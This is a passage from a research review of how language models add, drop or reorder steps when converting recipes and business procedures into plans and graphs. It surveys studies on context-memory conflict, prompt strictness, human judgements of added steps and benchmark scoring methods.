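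Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested whether well-known facts are harder to override. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, answered a question such as who directed a certain film. They then read a sentence naming somebody else and answered again. The more views the film's Wikipedia page had, the less often the models changed their answer. Each increase in page views of roughly 2.7 times cut the odds of a change by 31–40%. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a similar pattern for capital cities in 17 of 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested.

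Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the habit explanation into mathematical form. In their model, a prompt activates two paths to an answer, a correct one that respects the decisive detail and a shortcut that was more common in training. F is how frequent each path was in training, and C is how confidently each path leads to its own answer:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (F_shortcut / F_correct) × (C_shortcut / C_correct)

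Hu and colleagues give the example of choosing whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. They assume that the ratio of the C terms is at least one, so the model takes the shortcut if it was the more frequent path. They also assume that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two paths, although a source procedure is supposed to shift it. The theorem therefore describes a model that already ignores the text, and doesn't predict when a model will start to ignore it.

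The tests by Hu and colleagues are more informative. On 500 everyday choices like the car wash, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. In another test, models had to pick the scientist who matched a biography. They often picked someone ruled out by a fact they gave correctly when asked separately, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. But Hu and colleagues took the tempting cues for the everyday choices from a database of word associations, so the link to training frequency is still an inference.

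The habit could also come from fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 questions that go against the conventions of such examples, such as requests for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the ordinary version 40.3%, so thinking before answering may help a model to break a convention. If the example answers about cooking tended to end with serving tips, a model could have learned to add them, but this is a guess that the benchmark doesn't test.

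None of these studies measures whether a model adds more steps to procedures that were common in its training data, so this part of the habit explanation is conjecture. The role of the ambiguous request is also conjecture, but it would be easy to test by asking for a copy of a recipe's steps in one prompt and a complete set of instructions in another.

### Four business processes, reversed and shuffled

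When a text contradicts the usual procedure, a model that writes the usual version anyway is departing from the text, not just filling a gap in it. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), Kourani, Antonov and colleagues made such texts from four business processes: taking a sales order, running a booking system, handling complaints and carrying out an internal audit. They range from 8 to 24 activities.

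Each process had three versions. The conventional version runs in the normal order. The reversed version runs backwards, so the sales order process starts with a confirmation to the customer and ends with the customer's first enquiry. The shuffled version keeps the structure of the conventional diagram but swaps the activity names at random.

Ten language models, all released by July 2025, received each version either as a written description or as an event log, a record of which activities happened in what order over many runs of the process. They turned these sources into formal process models, which software can convert into BPMN diagrams. They did this once with a standard prompt and once with a strict prompt, which had the added instruction to disregard background knowledge and rely fully on the input.

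Kourani and colleagues then compared each result with all three versions of the process, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 based on the relative order of the activities. They counted a reversion when the source was reversed or shuffled but the result was closest to the conventional process. In the case of tea, the steps in the source would be to take out the bag, wait four minutes and then pour on the water, and the model would return a plan for ordinary tea.

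Ten models, four processes and two altered versions give 80 conflict cases for each combination of source and prompt.

| Source | Prompt | Reversions | Share of 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Standard | 27 | 34% |
| Text | Strict | 13 | 16% |
| Event log | Standard | 20 | 25% |
| Event log | Strict | 10 | 12.5% |

These rates are slightly too low because the totals include results whose three scores were all below 0.1. Such results are too poor to resemble anything, and the team didn't count them as reversions. With text and the standard prompt, the published scores include six of them, and leaving them out raises the rate from 34% to 36%. In three more cases, the conventional process tied for the highest score. The other 44 results were closest to their source, so the models followed the text more often than not.

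In some cases, the model reverted completely to the conventional process. Kimi K2 received the reversed log of the sales order and returned a process with a similarity of 1.00 to the conventional one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the ten models on conventional texts with the standard prompt, at 0.80, but its average fell to 0.33 on the reversed texts and 0.11 on the shuffled ones. Tests on ordinary procedures alone would not have revealed this drop. For the shuffled complaint process, Gemini's result had a similarity of 0.12 to the process in the text and 0.80 to the conventional process.

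The results also depended heavily on the process. With text and the standard prompt, all ten models reverted on the reversed booking system, none did on the reversed complaint process, and seven did on the shuffled complaint process. The overall rate of 34% averages very uneven results, so four other processes could have given quite a different figure.

### What the strict prompt achieved

The strict prompt halved the number of reversions, but the results didn't always become more faithful to the source. The following similarities to the correct version are averages of the published scores for text over all ten models and four processes.

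| Version in the text | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Reversed | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The gain on shuffled texts is large. On reversed texts there is almost none, even though the models reverted to the usual process less often. For example, with the strict prompt, the process OpenAI's o3 drew for the reversed booking system became less similar to the conventional process (from 0.45 to 0.13), but also less similar to the process in the text (from 0.19 to 0.14).

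Grok 3 Mini did much better with the event log of the same process. Under the standard prompt, its result scored 0.75 against the conventional version and 0.19 against the reversed one. Under the strict prompt, it scored 0.19 against the conventional version and 0.75 against the reversed one.

Telling the models to stick to the text did not lower their average score on conventional processes, though Qwen3 fell from 0.73 to 0.46. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because only one score was published per case. On this evidence, the instruction is worth including in a prompt, but somebody still has to check the plan.

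### Are larger models more faithful to the text?

Kourani and colleagues found no direct link between a model's size and its faithfulness. The model o4-mini, which they estimate has 60 billion parameters, had the best average on text under both prompts. It scored well above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they estimate has 1.5 trillion. Most of the sizes are estimates, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

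Fouilhé and colleagues did find a link between model size and reliance on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across 31 models with published sizes. Their prompts stated a false fact, such as the wrong capital for a country, and then asked about it. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. But some of the small models had never learned the facts, so they had no memorised answer to give. All ten models in the business experiment were probably trained on text about sales orders, so size may matter less there.

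### The right steps in the wrong order

The business experiment doesn't show that habit makes models add steps, because every prompt included the full list of permitted activity names. Kourani and colleagues included the list to make the scoring automatic. It excluded additions such as an extra credit check, so habit mainly changed the order of the steps.

The added-step and omitted-step rates defined earlier would not detect reordering. If a plan contains exactly the steps of a reversed recipe but puts them back in the usual order, both rates are zero. A list of permitted steps can prevent the model from adding milk to the tea, but it can't make the model follow the recipe's order.

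A habit strong enough to override the text would probably also add steps the text doesn't mention. Running the same prompts without the list of names would have tested this, but the results would have been harder to score. Someone would have had to decide, for example, whether "verify order" was a new step or another name for "check order".

Models also depart from procedures that have no usual version to revert to. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on randomly generated arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. In many of the failures, the model carried out too few steps or never gave an answer.

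Some of the low scores on reversed and shuffled processes may therefore reflect ordinary difficulty. A version with meaningless activity names, such as A, B and C, would have shown how much. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the reversions to the conventional process, because random mistakes would rarely produce that process.

### When the task decides which source wins

Telling models to use only the text worked much better on simple facts than on business processes. When Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence before a question and told the models to answer "Based ONLY on document", they gave the answer in that sentence nearly 100% of the time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge instead, they still followed the false sentence in 6–71% of cases, depending on the model. Without either instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, or 85.1% if it had already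 given its own answer.

Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is much easier, though, since the answer is a name that the model can copy from the prompt. A plan requires many such decisions. If a model followed the text with 99% reliability at each of 24 steps, and the steps were independent, it would follow the text throughout the procedure only 79% of the time.

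Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, measured what changes when a model has to do more than copy. They first identified each model's beliefs, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with them. When Mistral-7B had to copy the sentence containing the answer, it scored about 77% whether the passage agreed with its belief or plausibly contradicted it. When it had to choose an answer using only the passage, accuracy fell from 65.3% with agreeing passages to 28.5% with plausible contradictions. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also lost about 31 points on this task when the passage was an implausible contradiction.

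Reasoning from a false statement is harder still. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. In the paper's tests on cause and effect, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with common knowledge, 60–75% when it added new information, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted common knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its score on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

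Turning a recipe into a plan mixes these tasks. Writing down "Leave it for four minutes" is copying, but working out that somebody has to boil the water takes outside knowledge. An instruction to ignore all background knowledge, if followed perfectly, would remove the implied steps along with the unsupported ones. A better instruction might allow only the steps that the text requires, but the business experiment didn't test one.

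A more forceful instruction doesn't reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on two small models. From the weakest wording to the strongest, Mistral-7B's average score over four tasks rose from 45.7% to 49.5%, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%.

Repeating the passage worked better. It improved accuracy when the models were supposed to rely on the passage, and it worked about as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right, or better. Karim and colleagues saw a far larger gain from repetition in their test with filler text. Putting a procedure in the prompt twice would be easy to try.

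Pushing a model to follow the prompt more closely can cause errors when the prompt is wrong. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 71 tasks in which a user states something false. In one task, the user says that sushi comes from Korea and asks for the import tariff, and most of the agents calculated it for Korea. Success rates ranged from 7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 68% for MiniMax-M3. Someone converting a safety procedure into a plan might want the model to point out a dangerous mistake in the text rather than silently correct it.

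Small changes in wording can decide the outcome. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, changing only the form of the question, and not the false statement, shifted a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. A result from one prompt template, including the strict prompt in the business experiment, may not carry over to another.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers have traced some of this competition to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Context heads" mainly promote the answer in the prompt, while "memory heads" mainly promote the memorised one. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied these heads in three small models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

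Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. To test whether these heads caused the behaviour, Pandere and colleagues switched off the five most important context heads. The untuned models then followed the prompt 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Switching off five random heads in the later layers made almost no difference.

Tuning did change the balance between the two sources. Given a bare false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the untuned models followed it in 65–87% of cases and the tuned ones in 22–37%. When the false claim came in a fluent passage, such as one describing Messi's basketball career, both kinds followed it in at least 88% of cases. The reversed business texts were several sentences long, but the example Kourani and colleagues print gives no reason for its strange order. Adding a sentence that explains why the company works this way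 might make a model more likely to follow that order.

Tuning affects model families differently. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it made Ministral's instruction-following models rely more on memory, by 21 percentage points on average, but made Qwen3 models rely less on memory, by 13 points. They also found that the two competing answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network, where Pandere and colleagues located most of the attention heads they identified.

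Earlier researchers had found that they could make a model rely more or less on its prompt by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction. But *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove the model uses that direction when no one is steering it. All this work also concerns single facts, often with one-word answers. It is unknown whether the same heads determine if a plan includes a cooling step.

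*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method for detecting unsupported content directly. A second model reads a source text followed by a new sentence. A simple classifier, called a probe, then uses that model's internal activity at the final full stop to estimate whether the source supports the sentence. On news summaries, the probe reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.97 to 0.99. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts the beginning, it reached 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter model and 0.84 with a larger one.

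O'Neill and colleagues also used the probe's direction to steer a small model while it wrote summaries. Steering one way raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. Steering equally hard the other way lowered it to 35%, but 84% of those summaries repeated themselves, so this isn't yet a practical way to prevent hallucinations.

For plans, the probe could read the source procedure and then each step, and flag the steps that lack support. It might have trouble detecting the most common additions. The unsupported sentences in its news tests came from a GPT-4.1 model told to make up a detail, and such details may be easier to spot than natural errors. O'Neill and colleagues also say they haven't tested additions that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. Letting a casserole cool is one such addition, and it might be too ordinary for the probe to detect.

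## How human readers judge added steps

Many added steps help the person who follows the plan, so it seems odd to call those steps errors. In *Large Language Models as Sous Chefs*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked for such steps when they had GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, rewrite recipes to make them easier to follow. Their prompt contained the original recipe, its ingredients and six permitted operations: keep a step, delete it, revise it, split it, combine it with another, or add a new one for clarity. The example for adding a step was "Preheat the oven to 350 F", to be used when the recipe implied it. Garg and colleagues called the same step a hallucination in the corn casserole, which bakes at that temperature.

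Garg and colleagues wanted a faithful copy of a procedure in another form. Hwang and colleagues wanted a better recipe, and they call a helpful addition an "elaboration" and a harmful one a "hallucination". That distinction depends on what the addition does for the cook, not on whether the text implies it. Warming the mug in the tea plan is unsupported by the text, but it keeps the tea hot, so it could well be an elaboration.

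Researchers who work on other kinds of text define hallucination differently, so the same added step in a plan for making tea can count as a hallucination under one standard but not another. *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (2023) studies explanations added to news articles to make them easier to read. It classes these explanations as hallucinations because the original text doesn't contain them, even though the aim was to add them. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which deals with instructions for patients leaving hospital, uses the word for clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails.

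| An addition is an error if... | Boil the water | Warm the mug | Add salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| the source doesn't contain it | error | error | error |
| the source neither contains nor entails it | fine | error | error |
| it makes the result worse | fine | fine | error |

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how much the choice of standard can matter. They studied short factual answers, which people had labelled as hallucinated only if they contained a contradiction or a false detail. An AI judge applied a stricter standard, under which the reference must support everything in the answer, and wrongly flagged 52.9% of the acceptable answers in one test. Removing the extra material from the answers lowered this to 23.2%. Valjakka and colleagues still consider the stricter standard appropriate for tasks such as summarising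 a document. Turning a written procedure into a plan is closer to summarising than to answering a quiz question.

### Judging one step at a time

Hwang and colleagues recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each annotator saw the ingredients and one full recipe, called Recipe A. The other version, Recipe B, appeared one step at a time, because the team worried that comparing two long recipes side by side would be tiring. The team randomly chose whether the original or the revision was Recipe A.

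For each step of Recipe B, the annotator said whether Recipe A included it, either as a step or as part of one. If not, the annotator judged whether the step was valid, meaning that a cook could reasonably expect to do it when making this dish. The annotator also said what was wrong with any invalid step, but a software bug lost these answers. *Zero-Shot Anticipation for Instructional Activities* (2018) had used a similar sequence for predicted recipe steps. Three raters first scored how well a prediction matched the real step and then, if it didn't match at all, how plausible it was.

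Accepting "part of a step" as a match avoids a problem with the added-step rate defined earlier, which goes up whenever a model splits a long step. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 turned a six-step recipe for mini apple pies into ten steps. One-to-one matching would give an added-step rate of at least 40%, although the model had mostly divided a long instruction about filling and sealing the pies. Hwang and colleagues found no hallucinations in the ten-step version.

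They don't mention that the revision left out the vent in the top crust. Someone checking only for missing steps could easily overlook this, since the revision still includes the step of putting the top on.

### Six added steps

The team collected usable results for eight recipes, with three annotators each, and decided the step questions by majority vote. The original was Recipe A for four of the recipes. The revisions of these four had 43 steps in total, and the annotators found 37 of them in the originals. They considered five of the other six valid and found no original steps missing from the revisions.

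- Added-step rate = 6/43 = 14%
- Invalid-step rate = 1/43 = 2%
- Valid share of added steps = 5/6 = 83%

The last figure looks good for the model, but six steps can't establish much. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a small sample, takes the observed share p = 5/6, the sample size n = 6 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.44 to 0.97

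The true share of valid additions could therefore be anywhere from under half to nearly all. Even this range holds only if the six steps are independent, but they come from just four recipes.

An added step can be valid without being implied by the recipe. Adding milk to tea, for example, would count as valid because many people expect to do it. The results don't show how many of the five valid additions were implied by the recipe and how many were unsupported but sensible.

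For the other four recipes, the revision was Recipe A, and the annotators checked the original's steps against it. They found 43 of the 49 steps in the revision and judged only two of the remaining six valid. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3.5 had removed unnecessary steps. The sample is again tiny, with an interval of 10% to 70%, but human authors plausibly write unnecessary steps too. When Rahmani and colleagues prepared their wikiHow procedures, they had GPT-4.1 delete encouragements, asides and optional variations.

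The annotators agreed with each other fairly well. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for whether a step was included and 0.73 for whether it was valid. Chang and colleagues had more trouble when they asked people to find critical failures in whole plans. In early trials, many annotators either flagged every difference from the reference or missed obvious failures in plans that read smoothly. Agreement, measured on a similar scale by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.273. Better training materials and a qualification test raised it to 0.593.

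Added steps may be hard to judge partly because of the question judges are asked. The grading guide that Chang and colleagues give to AI judges lists an "unnecessary" extra action as a possible failure but accepts additions that are "neutral or practical". Putting a saucer under the mug seems to be unnecessary, neutral and practical, so it could fit either rule. A question about one step at a time is probably easier to answer, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

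### Which recipe readers preferred

Overall, annotators preferred the revision in 15 of 24 comparisons (62.5%). Hwang and colleagues report the percentages separately for each order of presentation.

| Recipe shown in full | Preferred the revision | Preferred the original | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Annotators chose the recipe they had seen in full 17 times out of 24. Reading the other one in pieces, with questions in between, may have made it seem worse. Each order was used in half the comparisons, so this bias should partly cancel out in the overall figure. But if annotators had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about one time in five.

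Besides adding steps, GPT-3.5 split long ones and removed chatty remarks. Either change could have made a recipe more appealing, so even a clear preference for the revisions wouldn't have proved that readers liked the added steps. The annotators' median familiarity with the dishes was only 2.5 out of 5, so they may have accepted some additions that an experienced cook would reject.

### What expert users object to

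Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, tested their own chat assistant, KICoPro, which turns descriptions of business processes into BPMN diagrams. Five process-modelling experts from one organisation tried it for two weeks, using two descriptions supplied by the researchers and others of their own, then discussed it in a focus group and filled in questionnaires.

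The experts said that the assistant didn't ask questions when a description was ambiguous. It filled the gaps with unstated assumptions, and so produced complete diagrams from incomplete descriptions. Suppose a description says that a manager approves each order but doesn't say what happens to a rejected one. An assistant could add a task to cancel the order, even though the company sends it back to the sales team. A human modeller would ask, and might discover that nobody had agreed on an answer.

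In the questionnaires, the assistant averaged 67.2 out of 100 for usability, just under the usual benchmark of 68. Trust averaged 48.8%, well below the 60% that Lauer and colleagues suggest as acceptable, and diagram quality averaged 54.4%. The experts gave only 1.8 out of 5 when asked whether they could rely on the output to be correct, but 3.8 for the level of detail, the highest score of any quality question. A tool that fills gaps with plausible material might well get this combination of scores, but the study can't confirm this because nobody counted the added steps. The experts also reported that diagrams of long descriptions often covered only part of the process.

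An addition that readers find plausible may still not be what the author meant. Roth, Anthonio and Sauer (2023), in *SemEval-2022 Task 7*, collected sentences from wikiHow that an editor had clarified by inserting a word or phrase. Language models generated four alternatives to each insertion, and crowdworkers rated all five. On average, nearly two of the five were plausible. Some of the plausible insertions differed only in wording, but others changed the instruction. In advice on choosing a hairdresser, "call and ask questions" could mean calling one salon or calling every salon on the list. If a model writes one reading into a plan without mentioning the other, readers can't tell from the plan that the original instruction was ambiguous.

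Experts don't necessarily notice additions, either. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) asked GPT-4 to make 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines clearer without changing their content. Three intensive care pharmacists compared the results with the originals. At least one pharmacist reported an addition in 7 of the 153 subsections, a change of meaning in 18 and an omission in 30. In one case, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) had become "hypertension" (high blood pressure).

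At least one of the three pharmacists reported an addition in seven subsections. Only one pharmacist did so in six of these, and two did in the seventh. Jones and colleagues give an agreement score of 0.97 for additions, which is high mainly because all three pharmacists agreed that most subsections had none. Fleiss's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is only about 0.11, although it tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. Either the pharmacists missed some additions or they disagreed about what counted as one, so a check by a single expert may not be enough.

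### When an addition helps and when it harms

How readers judge an added step depends largely on their experience. A beginner may need to be told to preheat the oven, and *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) cites earlier research in which language learners and other readers benefited from added explanations. Beginners need such additions more than experts do, but they are also less able to spot a bad one. The experts who tested KICoPro made this point about colleagues with no modelling experience, who they thought would need better diagrams than they did.

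Marking added steps would let beginners use them without mistaking them for part of the source. A plan could link each sourced step to the sentence it came from and label the others "added". Experts could then skip the added steps or check them first, and an author could see where the source had a gap.

Some experiments on other kinds of AI-generated text support this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a display that shows how many of a text's claims have been verified. Among their 81 participants, those who saw the display distinguished true from fabricated text by a wide margin, while those who didn't see it could not detectably distinguish the two. The display was idealised, so a real system that made labelling mistakes would probably help less. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check data that an AI had extracted from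 documents. Showing the relevant passage worked about as well as showing the whole source, and was faster. Explanations written by a language model made people less likely to notice errors. A label on an added step should therefore identify the source, or indicate that there is none, instead of giving the model's reasons.

Labels may not change what readers do with a plan, though. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that matches an AI's claims with evidence from research papers, 26 researchers trusted the AI's answers less when they used the tool but edited them no differently. They were short of time, and the tool was slow and complicated. The model may also label its own work badly. When Hwang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to identify which of the six operations it had used for each step, it nearly always labeled the step as unchanged. Comparing the finished plan with the source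 in a separate pass seems safer than relying on the model's own labels.

The case for forbidding added steps is strongest for binding operating procedures, because someone with authority has approved the steps and staff may have to follow all of them. Even a sensible extra safety check takes time and gives someone a duty that nobody assigned. Labels that mark steps as additions can also disappear when a company copies the plan into another document or runs it as software. In *Emergency Operation Scheme Generation for Urban Rail Transit Train Door Systems*, railway experts could pass a generated emergency procedure as usable only if it gave tasks to the right people, contained actions that staff could carry out and, where the system drew on source documents, met the citation requirements.

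A strict ban on added steps also preserves omissions in the source. If the written procedure doesn't say that someone must switch off the power, a perfectly faithful plan won't either. For binding procedures, it is probably best to keep additions out of the plan and have the model list the gaps separately, as questions for whoever is responsible for the procedure. That person can then correct the source, so that the missing step becomes an approved one.

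## Plans scored against a reference

Checking plans by hand is slow, and even the pharmacists in the guideline study rarely agreed on which passages were additions. Most benchmarks therefore use software to compare a model's plan with a reference plan that somebody has already accepted as correct. The software counts the matching steps to calculate precision, which falls when the model's plan has extra steps, and recall, which falls when steps are missing.

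Both figures depend on what counts as a match. Suppose the reference for the corn casserole is the recipe's own four lines, and a model returns five steps:

1. Mix the corn with the crackers and the egg.
2. Stir in the melted butter and the pepper.
3. Put the mixture in a buttered baking dish.
4. Dot it with the remaining butter.
5. Bake at 350°F for 1 hour.

The model's five-step plan differs from the four-step reference only in splitting the first step in two. Under one-to-one matching, four of the five steps match, so precision is 80%, recall is 100% and the added-step rate is 20%. A stricter scorer might reject both halves because neither is similar enough to the whole step. It would then count the harmless split as two additions and an omission, lowering precision to 60% and recall to 75%.

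A looser rule compares each plan step with the most similar reference step, even if another plan step has already matched it. Plans then lose no points for splitting one reference step into two, but they also lose none for repeating a step, such as baking the casserole twice.

An entailment model judges whether one text follows from another, so it can compare a plan with its source without pairing up steps. Plan steps that don't follow from the source count as additions, and source lines that don't follow from the plan count as omissions.

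| Rule | Split step | "Bake" repeated | "Let it cool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | addition | addition | addition |
| Most similar step | fine | fine | addition |
| Entailment | fine | fine | addition |

Entailment is also the closest of the three to the definition of an unsupported step, because a step that the text requires should follow from the text. But a small entailment model may not infer from "melted butter" that someone has to melt the butter. Like the two rates, checking entailment one step at a time misses steps in the wrong order.

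### Turning documents into graphs

In *PAGED*, Du, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 3,394 documents paired with graphs, about ten times as many as in any earlier collection. They started with existing diagrams of business processes, cut each one into small pieces, turned the pieces into sentences with templates, and had ChatGPT rewrite the sentences as fluent text. They then used a two-way entailment measure called the FINE score to check whether the text had lost anything from the graph or added anything to it.

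The team instructed ChatGPT not to add new actions when rewriting. They still found a few inconsistent actions, which they corrected with handwritten rules and manual edits.

Each text in PAGED comes from a reference graph, so a step that appears only in a model's graph is probably missing from the text too. This makes PAGED well suited to measuring added steps, although its texts presumably have fewer gaps than procedures that people write for each other. But Du and colleagues applied the FINE score only to their own documents, and scored the graphs that models extracted from those documents in a different way.

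For actions, they used the looser matching rule. Precision is based on the partial credit each action in the model's graph gets for word sequences it shares with the most similar reference action. Recall is the same calculation in the other direction, from the reference to the model's graph. They published only the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. This rule does not penalize repeated steps, and an invented step can get some credit by sharing words with a real one.

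Branching points are scored more generously. A branching point counts as correct if it has the right type and at least one of the steps connected to it matches. If a text says only what happens to approved orders and a model adds a branch that cancels rejected ones, the branching point can still count as correct. The invented branch instead lowers precision for actions and for arrows. An arrow counts as correct only if its type and the elements at both ends match the reference.

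The models were better at finding actions than at working out how those actions fit together. GPT-3.5, with three worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.681 for actions but only 0.173 for branches where one or more options can apply. Llama 2 reached 0.744 for actions after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data. Both models are old, but the gap persists in newer ones.

Du and colleagues tried to improve the branches in plans by checking them automatically. If two conditions contradict each other, such as a card being available and unavailable, the branch should allow only one. If they are compatible, such as wanting food and wanting drinks, it should allow both. Feedback from these checks improved the branches, especially those that allow several options.

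Another of their checks suggests doing steps in parallel if they involve different objects, partly because a good graph should save time. That could make a plan less faithful, because a text may put two steps in sequence for an unstated reason. A model that follows the suggestion would then invent a parallel branch without adding any steps.

### Repairing the graph

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement*, extended this kind of feedback in a system called text2flow. A language model drafts a graph from the document. A simulator then runs the graph 10,000 times, choosing branches at random, and records problems such as dead ends. A language model turns these into suggested repairs. Another check compares the branches and arrows with the wording of the text. The system passes at most three suggestions back to the model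 that drafted the graph, and repeats the process once if problems remain.

The table gives F1 scores on PAGED. The scores in all three columns come from prompts with three worked examples, but the two papers describe the test set differently, so comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are approximate.

| Element | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with text2flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
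| Branches: exactly one option | 0.477 | 0.792 | 0.831 |
| Branches: one or more options | 0.173 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| Branches: all in parallel | 0.388 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Arrows between successive steps | 0.408 | 0.434 | 0.484 |
| Arrows with a condition | 0.158 | 0.302 | 0.357 |

The repairs helped most with branches and arrows. The score for actions rose by only 1.3 points with GPT-4o and by 0.3 to 1.4 points with three of the other four models, though it rose by 9.3 points with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. This pattern makes sense, since a simulator can detect dead ends but not steps that don't belong in the procedure.

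In tests with GPT-4o, Ying and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without any feedback, scores fell most noticeably for branches with several options and for conditional arrows. Using only the simulator or only the comparison with the text made branches and constraints worse, so the two kinds of feedback seem to complement each other. Sending every suggestion at once also made the results worse. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and the full system used about twice as many tokens as a prompt with examples alone.

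None of these results measures added steps separately. An F1 of 0.782 for actions could come from a precision of 65% and a recall of 98%, in which case about a third of the steps would be additions and almost nothing would be missing. The same score could also come from a precision of 98% and a recall of 65%. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that wanted a faithful copy of its procedure.

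The repair instructions could lead the model to add steps that aren't in the document, because they tell it to prefer adding or reconnecting parts of the graph to deleting them. They also let it suggest "minimal additions to ensure graph connectivity" when the document lacks information. For example, if a procedure doesn't cover rejected orders, the simulator would report a dead end in a faithful graph, and the easiest repair would be to invent a next step.

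The rise in action scores suggests that this didn't happen often on PAGED, or that other repairs outweighed it. But PAGED's texts come from complete diagrams, so they should rarely contain such gaps, and real business documents probably contain more.

### A benchmark that reports both rates

Tsuruta and Kumagai (2025), in *MatPROV*, reported precision and recall separately. They used language models to extract 2,367 procedures for making materials from 1,568 scientific papers, and tested the method on 25 papers that an expert had converted by hand. Their graphs have nodes for materials, tools and operations, and arrows that show each operation's inputs and outputs. The prompt included the instruction "Do NOT paraphrase, infer, generalize, or modify the original wording."

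Subtracting precision and recall from 100% gives the shares of added and omitted nodes.

| Model and prompt | Added nodes | Omitted nodes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | 27.3% | 32.7% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 14.5% | 33.1% | 0.751 |
| o4-mini, zero-shot | 15.6% | 20.1% | 0.821 |
| o4-mini, best single example | 10.8% | 14.9% | 0.871 |

Moving from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 nearly halved the additions but didn't change the omissions. Moving from GPT-4.1 to o4-mini, a reasoning model, cut the omissions by more than a third but left the additions about the same. The F1 score rose by five to seven points both times, so readers can't tell from F1 alone which type of error decreased.

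Tsuruta and Kumagai tried five different worked examples in the prompt, and only the most complex, with 20 nodes, reduced both kinds of error. With the other four, the share of added nodes was between 14.2% and 16.8%, about the same as with no example. They picked the best example by its results on the test papers, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller on new papers.

Some added nodes may be mislabeled rather than invented, since a node with the wrong label counts as an addition and the missing correct node counts as an omission. The team reduced this problem by accepting variants such as "Ar" for "Argon" and "mechanical ball-milling" for "ball-milling", but a single expert wrote the list and could easily have missed some. An error in a node also makes every arrow attached to it wrong, which is partly why arrows scored lower than nodes, with a precision of 81.7% and a recall of 78.0% in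 the best setting.

If a model extracts more procedures from a paper than the expert did, the scoring ignores the extra ones, so the model could invent an entire synthesis without losing points.

The format also makes the model add nodes that may not come from the paper. Every operation must have an output, and the prompt prescribes its name, so crushing produces a "crushed sample" even if the paper never mentions one. The expert followed the same convention, so these nodes match the reference and count as correct. This is a sensible way to handle additions that a format requires, as long as users know which parts of the graph come from the paper.

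### Marking up a recipe

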